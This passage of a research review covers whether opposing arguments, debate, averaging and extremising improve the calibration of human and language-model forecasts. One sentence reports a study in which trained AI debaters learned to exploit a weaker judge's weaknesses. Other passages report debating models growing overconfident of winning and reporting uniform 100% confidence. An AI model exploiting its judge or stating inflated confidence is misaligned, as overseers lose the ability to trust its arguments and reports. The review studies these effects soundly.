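Even when one model plays every role, a designer can give the advocates information the judge lacks. Each advocate could search for documents separately and quote them, while a program checks the quotations. The judge would then learn things it didn't know, as in the experiment by Khan's group. An advocate could refute a false claim about the clock's past movements by quoting the Bulletin's records, but quotations can't settle how much weight to give a new war. Most of the disagreement about a forecast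 is usually about how to weigh such evidence.

Training debaters might also make debate more useful than prompting them does. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training debaters with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Picking a winner is also the wrong task for a forecaster. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.30, the advocates for "yes" and "no" are both defending answers that are too extreme, and knowing who argued better doesn't give the judge the right number. All the experiments here that had correct answers used questions that were already settled. To test this arrangement on forecasts, a researcher would have to record the judge's probability before and after it read the two cases, then score both probabilities once the outcome was known.

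## Does stated confidence become more accurate?

Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, so evidence that opposing arguments correct mistakes doesn't show that they make stated probabilities more trustworthy. Psychologists studied the effect on calibration in people long before anyone studied it in language models. They usually started from the finding that people are overconfident. When people say they are 90% sure of their answers, typically only about 75% of those answers are correct.

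### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. In their first experiment, people chose between two answers to questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. They then answered new questions in the same way, but first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

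In the second experiment, people chose an answer, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each before stating their confidence. The table compares each group's results with and without the written reasons. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. The calibration penalty is the part of the Brier score that comes from gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

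| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |

Koriat and his colleagues conclude that only contrary reasons helped in the second experiment. The evidence from that experiment is weaker than this suggests, because the penalty fell by 0.006 both for people who wrote a reason against their answer and for people who wrote one reason for it and one against, though only the first fall was statistically significant. A follow-up supports the conclusion better, since 44 people who wrote a reason for each option before choosing showed no improvement. Koriat and his colleagues also noticed that people who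 wrote both kinds of reason often used the contrary one only to qualify the supporting one. A model prompted for pros and cons could do the same.

Writing out the reasons seems to have done more than lower people's confidence. A formula could have done that, and it would have removed much of the overconfidence. In the first experiment, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.246 to 0.209, whereas perfectly recalibrating the original probabilities would have lowered it only to 0.224. People also chose the right answer more often (66.9% against 62.9%), and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, although neither gain was significant by itself.

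The ratings of the reasons give less support to the argument view. People's confidence rose with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of their first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat's group suggest that having to find contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide how sure to be about a particular question. The exercise also did not improve calibration among lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case.

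### Ranges and repeated judgments

People can express confidence in an estimate of a quantity by giving a range that they are, for example, 80% sure contains the true value. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found much more overconfidence in such ranges than in choices between two answers. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow contains the true value only about 39% of the time.

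People did better when they gave the two ends of the range separately: a low value they were 90% sure was below the truth, and a high value they were 90% sure was above it. This leaves a 10% chance that the truth lies beyond each end, so the two values make an 80% range. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) compares this with research in which people judged probabilities less accurately when the question mentioned only one possibility ("How likely is x to occur?"). A likely reason for both results is that people consider what could make the value low, or the event fail, only when the question prompts them to. This is a mild form of opposition, because nobody has to argue for a side.

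Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, tested the averaging view on confidence. They had 256 people answer 25 general-knowledge questions twice, each time stating the probability that their answer was right. About half saw their first answers again and followed the four steps from the Basel experiment, which begin with assuming that the first answer was wrong. The others answered as if they were seeing the questions for the first time. If someone first chose Aristotle with 90% confidence and later chose the rival answer, Plato, with 70%, the researchers counted the second judgment as 30% for Aristotle and averaged the two to 60%.

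Averaging the two judgments improved Brier scores in both groups and in two older datasets that the researchers reanalysed. Most of the improvement came from reducing over- or underconfidence. The four steps made the two judgments slightly less alike, with a median correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for people who just answered again. The steps probably also increased the gain from averaging, by an estimated 0.28 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.59, so they may have added nothing.

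Keeping the more confident of the two judgments usually gave a worse score than keeping the first. In the researchers' simulations, this rule beat averaging only on questions that people get right more than 60% of the time. On a question such as whether Canberra or Sydney is Australia's capital, the most confident answer may well be the popular wrong one, Sydney.

Litvinova and colleagues also describe a trade-off from earlier work. Averaging two judgments that draw on the same knowledge cancels noise and improves calibration. When the judgments draw on different knowledge, averaging makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but makes the probabilities less accurate. An opposing prompt is supposed to bring out different knowledge, so the more it does this, the more the averaged probabilities need correcting.

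### What hedging costs

Suppose a model forecasts 95%, argues the other side and then forecasts 25%. The average is 60%. If such events happen with frequency q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast closer to q gets the lower, better score. If such events happen 90% of the time, the average scores 0.18 and the first forecast alone scores 0.0925. If they happen 60% of the time, the average scores 0.24 and the first forecast 0.3625. The break-even point is 77.5%, halfway between 60% and 95%. Averaging in the opposing forecast reduces the error when the true frequency is below that point and increases it when the frequency is above. At a true frequency of 90%, for example, the model goes from 5 points overconfident to 30 points underconfident.

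A forecaster usually faces both kinds of question without knowing which is which. Suppose the model forecasts 95% on equal numbers of each. Its expected score is 0.228, and averaging every forecast with 25% improves this to 0.210. Replacing every 95% with 75% improves it further, to 0.188, without any opposing argument. To beat 0.188, the opposing argument has to lower the forecast more on the questions where the model is too confident. If it left the forecast at 95% on the easier questions and lowered it to 60% on the harder ones, the score would be 0.166. An experiment that reports only a fall in overconfidence doesn't show whether forecasts fell more on the harder questions or by the same amount on all of them.

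### Pushing averages away from 50%

When an average of people's probability estimates is too close to 50%, statisticians can correct it by moving it further away, which is called extremising. Litvinova and colleagues summarise two reasons for doing this, from work by Baron and others. The first is that random error near the end of the scale can be large in only one direction, so someone whose private confidence is 97% might state 80% but can't state 114%. The second is that sensible people who know they lack some of the evidence stay closer to 50%. This caution is right for each person alone, but the group as a whole has more of the evidence, so a simple average of their estimates is too close to 50%.

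An example illustrates the second reason. Two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Squaring the odds of the average, which is the same as doubling its log-odds, gives 84%. If both forecasters had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right and squaring the odds would make the forecast overconfident.

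The next table applies this to the forecasts of 95% and 25%. It also includes their log-odds average, which starts further from 50% than the plain average.

| Method | Forecast | Expected score if events happen 90% of the time | Expected score if 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast alone | 95% | 0.093 | 0.363 |
| Plain average | 60% | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| Plain average with its odds squared | 69% | 0.133 | 0.249 |
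| Average in log-odds | 72% | 0.124 | 0.253 |

Here extremising recovers about half of what hedging lost on the easier questions and does little harm on the harder ones. It works less well when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. If events happen 60% of the time and the average is 40%, squaring the odds gives 31% and worsens the expected score from 0.28 to 0.33. Litvinova's group make the same point about human judgments, where extremising does more harm the more often people's favoured answers are wrong. They also expect one person's repeated judgments to need less extremising than judgments from different people, because the repeated judgments share more knowledge. The same reasoning applies to copies of one model.

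Extremising is harder to justify with an assigned opponent, because it assumes that each forecast is an honest estimate based on some evidence. A model whose prompt asked for a contrary view may forecast 25% without any evidence for it, and pushing the average back up then merely undoes the instruction. The right amount of correction also differs between models and kinds of question, so a forecaster has to estimate it from past questions with known outcomes. This can be worthwhile. Litvinova and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Turner and others in which recalibrating people's judgments before combining them improved accuracy by 26%. But Douven's models were already too extreme, and their forecasts apparently improved when his weights made them less extreme.

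### Debaters that become surer of winning

Averaging automatically moderates extreme forecasts, but nothing similar moderates the confidence a model states after arguing for a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate policy motions in pairs over three rounds. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two models' numbers should add up to about 100%.

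| Debate | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

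Each model stated its confidence just after writing its own speech and before reading its opponent's speech for that round. This timing may have raised the stated confidence, but it was the same in all three rounds, so it doesn't easily explain the increase from 50.0% to 57.1%. Part of the increase may come from two of the ten models, which began at 36% and 43%. If those two had returned to 50%, they would account for about 2 of the 7 points.

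These results fit the advocacy-bias view. Schwardmann found something similar in human debaters, whose confidence in their own side did not fall after an hour of hearing the other. But the models estimated who would win, not what was true, and a model can expect to win with a false case. Prasad and Nguyen also could not check the estimates against real results, because their AI judges often disagreed with one another and with themselves.

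When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think through why they would win and also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win", confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Telling a model that its opponent, really a copy of itself, was highly skilled limited the rise to 6.7 points. Considering the opposite slowed the rise in confidence but left most of the initial overconfidence in place.

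All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Later experiments have tested confidence on questions with correct answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. They were much more confident in the answer they finally agreed on than in their first answers. A model that kept its answer under criticism did not become less confident in it, and one that changed its answer often became more confident in the new one. The prompts had told the models to be confident, which probably explains part of this.

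Some of the increase in confidence may also have been justified. If two models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time. In 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer and the debate corrected it. Whether confidence rose too much depends on how much accuracy rose and how independent the two models' errors were.

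*The Cost of Consensus* measured how much more confident models were in right answers than in wrong ones. On hard exam questions, this difference was smaller after debate than after isolated self-correction, so confidence was a weaker sign of correctness. The difference was 1.4 percentage points instead of 4.2 for Qwen, 0.5 instead of 2.5 for Ministral, and 1.5 instead of 3.1 for Llama. The differences were very small in both conditions because between 79% and 96% of all the confidence scores were exactly 100.

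Open discussion seems to harm calibration less than arguing to win does. The models that discussed forecasts in Schneider and Schramm's study showed no clear change in calibration, but they had no side to argue for and were more capable than most of the models in the other experiments.

### Using contradictions to measure doubt

A designer can also use opposing claims to find out how unsure a model is, without trying to change its answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) observe in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about just because the claim appears in the prompt. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the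 total of 120% shows that the model is guessing.

The method has the model write several alternatives to its original answer, then asks it in separate calls how likely each answer is. If the confidences add up to more than 100%, the method divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. For example, if the model gives 60% to its original answer of 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, the total is 150%, and the confidence in 1980 falls to 40%. A small additional model identifies alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer, and the method gives these less weight. Finally, the method averages the result with the share of the model's ordinary sampled answers that match the original.

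The separate calls are essential because a model that sees all the alternatives at once can adjust its numbers to add up to 100%, which hides the contradiction. Earlier experiments that asked for several estimates in a single reply had a similar problem.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin used about ten model calls for each method except the single stated confidence. The table lists calibration error first and the Brier score second. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

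| Method | Qwen3-8B, trivia | GPT-4.1, harder factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 / 0.242 | 0.547 / 0.549 |
| Agreement among plain samples | 0.236 / 0.244 | 0.220 / 0.252 |
| Confidence divided by the total | 0.171 / 0.190 | 0.164 / 0.222 |
| Division and agreement combined | 0.097 / 0.155 | 0.089 / 0.183 |
| Combined, without token probabilities | – | 0.161 / 0.251 |

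The combined method used 32% more computation than ten plain samples from Qwen3-8B. Drawing 100 plain samples took 7.6 times as much computation as the combined method and still gave worse calibration. Here contradiction clearly beats plain resampling, even when resampling uses as much computation or far more, although half of the combined score comes from plain samples.

The advantage shrinks for users who can see only a model's text. All the rows except plain sampling rely on the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Without that probability, the method gave GPT-4.1 about the same Brier score as plain sampling and was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

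These were also questions about facts, with many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no forecast has only one alternative, its negation. The figures from Yuan's group imply that averaging in the answer to the reversed question doesn't improve the forecast, but contradictions between separate calls may still show which forecasts deserve less trust.

### Confidence as a guide during a debate

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes two common uses of confidence in debates: weighting each agent's claims and choosing whether to hold a debate at all. The second use has had some success in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where a system classified how the parts of an argument relate to one another. The final system held a debate on only 14% of cases. Debating every case improved 249 answers and worsened 236. Where the first answer had a low confidence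 margin (below 0.6), debate improved 54 answers and worsened 41. Where the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 answers, 62% of them for the worse. Neither of these last two splits is large enough to rule out chance, but the contrast fits the human evidence that disagreement helps most on hard questions.

Weighting claims by confidence is harder when almost every agent reports 100. In *The Cost of Consensus*, all the agents in a team reported the same confidence more than half the time for Qwen and Ministral, so weighting by confidence could not favor any agent's claim in those cases. Zhu and colleagues address this by training their debaters with rewards for high confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, when answers are correct and low ratings when they are wrong.

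Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, rather than from the confidence it states. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, used this measure on two copies of GPT-4o mini that discussed how to score school essays. One copy, the proposer, argued for a score range, and the other, the critic, looked for faults in that argument. GPT-5 mini then rated the quality of each copy's reasoning. The correlation between word-level confidence and rated quality averaged 0.34 for the proposer and 0.18 for the critic. Confidence also distinguished responses with a serious failure, such as invented evidence, from other responses 80% of the time for the proposer and 63% for the critic, where guessing would give 50%.

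A system that trusts confident text would therefore be less reliable when it reads the devil's advocate than when it reads the original case. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic chooses among many possible objections, so its wording is less predictable whether or not its criticism is good. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest for each aspect of quality. The results also come from one model and one kind of task. An AI judge rated the quality of the reasoning, but the experiment did not test whether the essay scores were correct.
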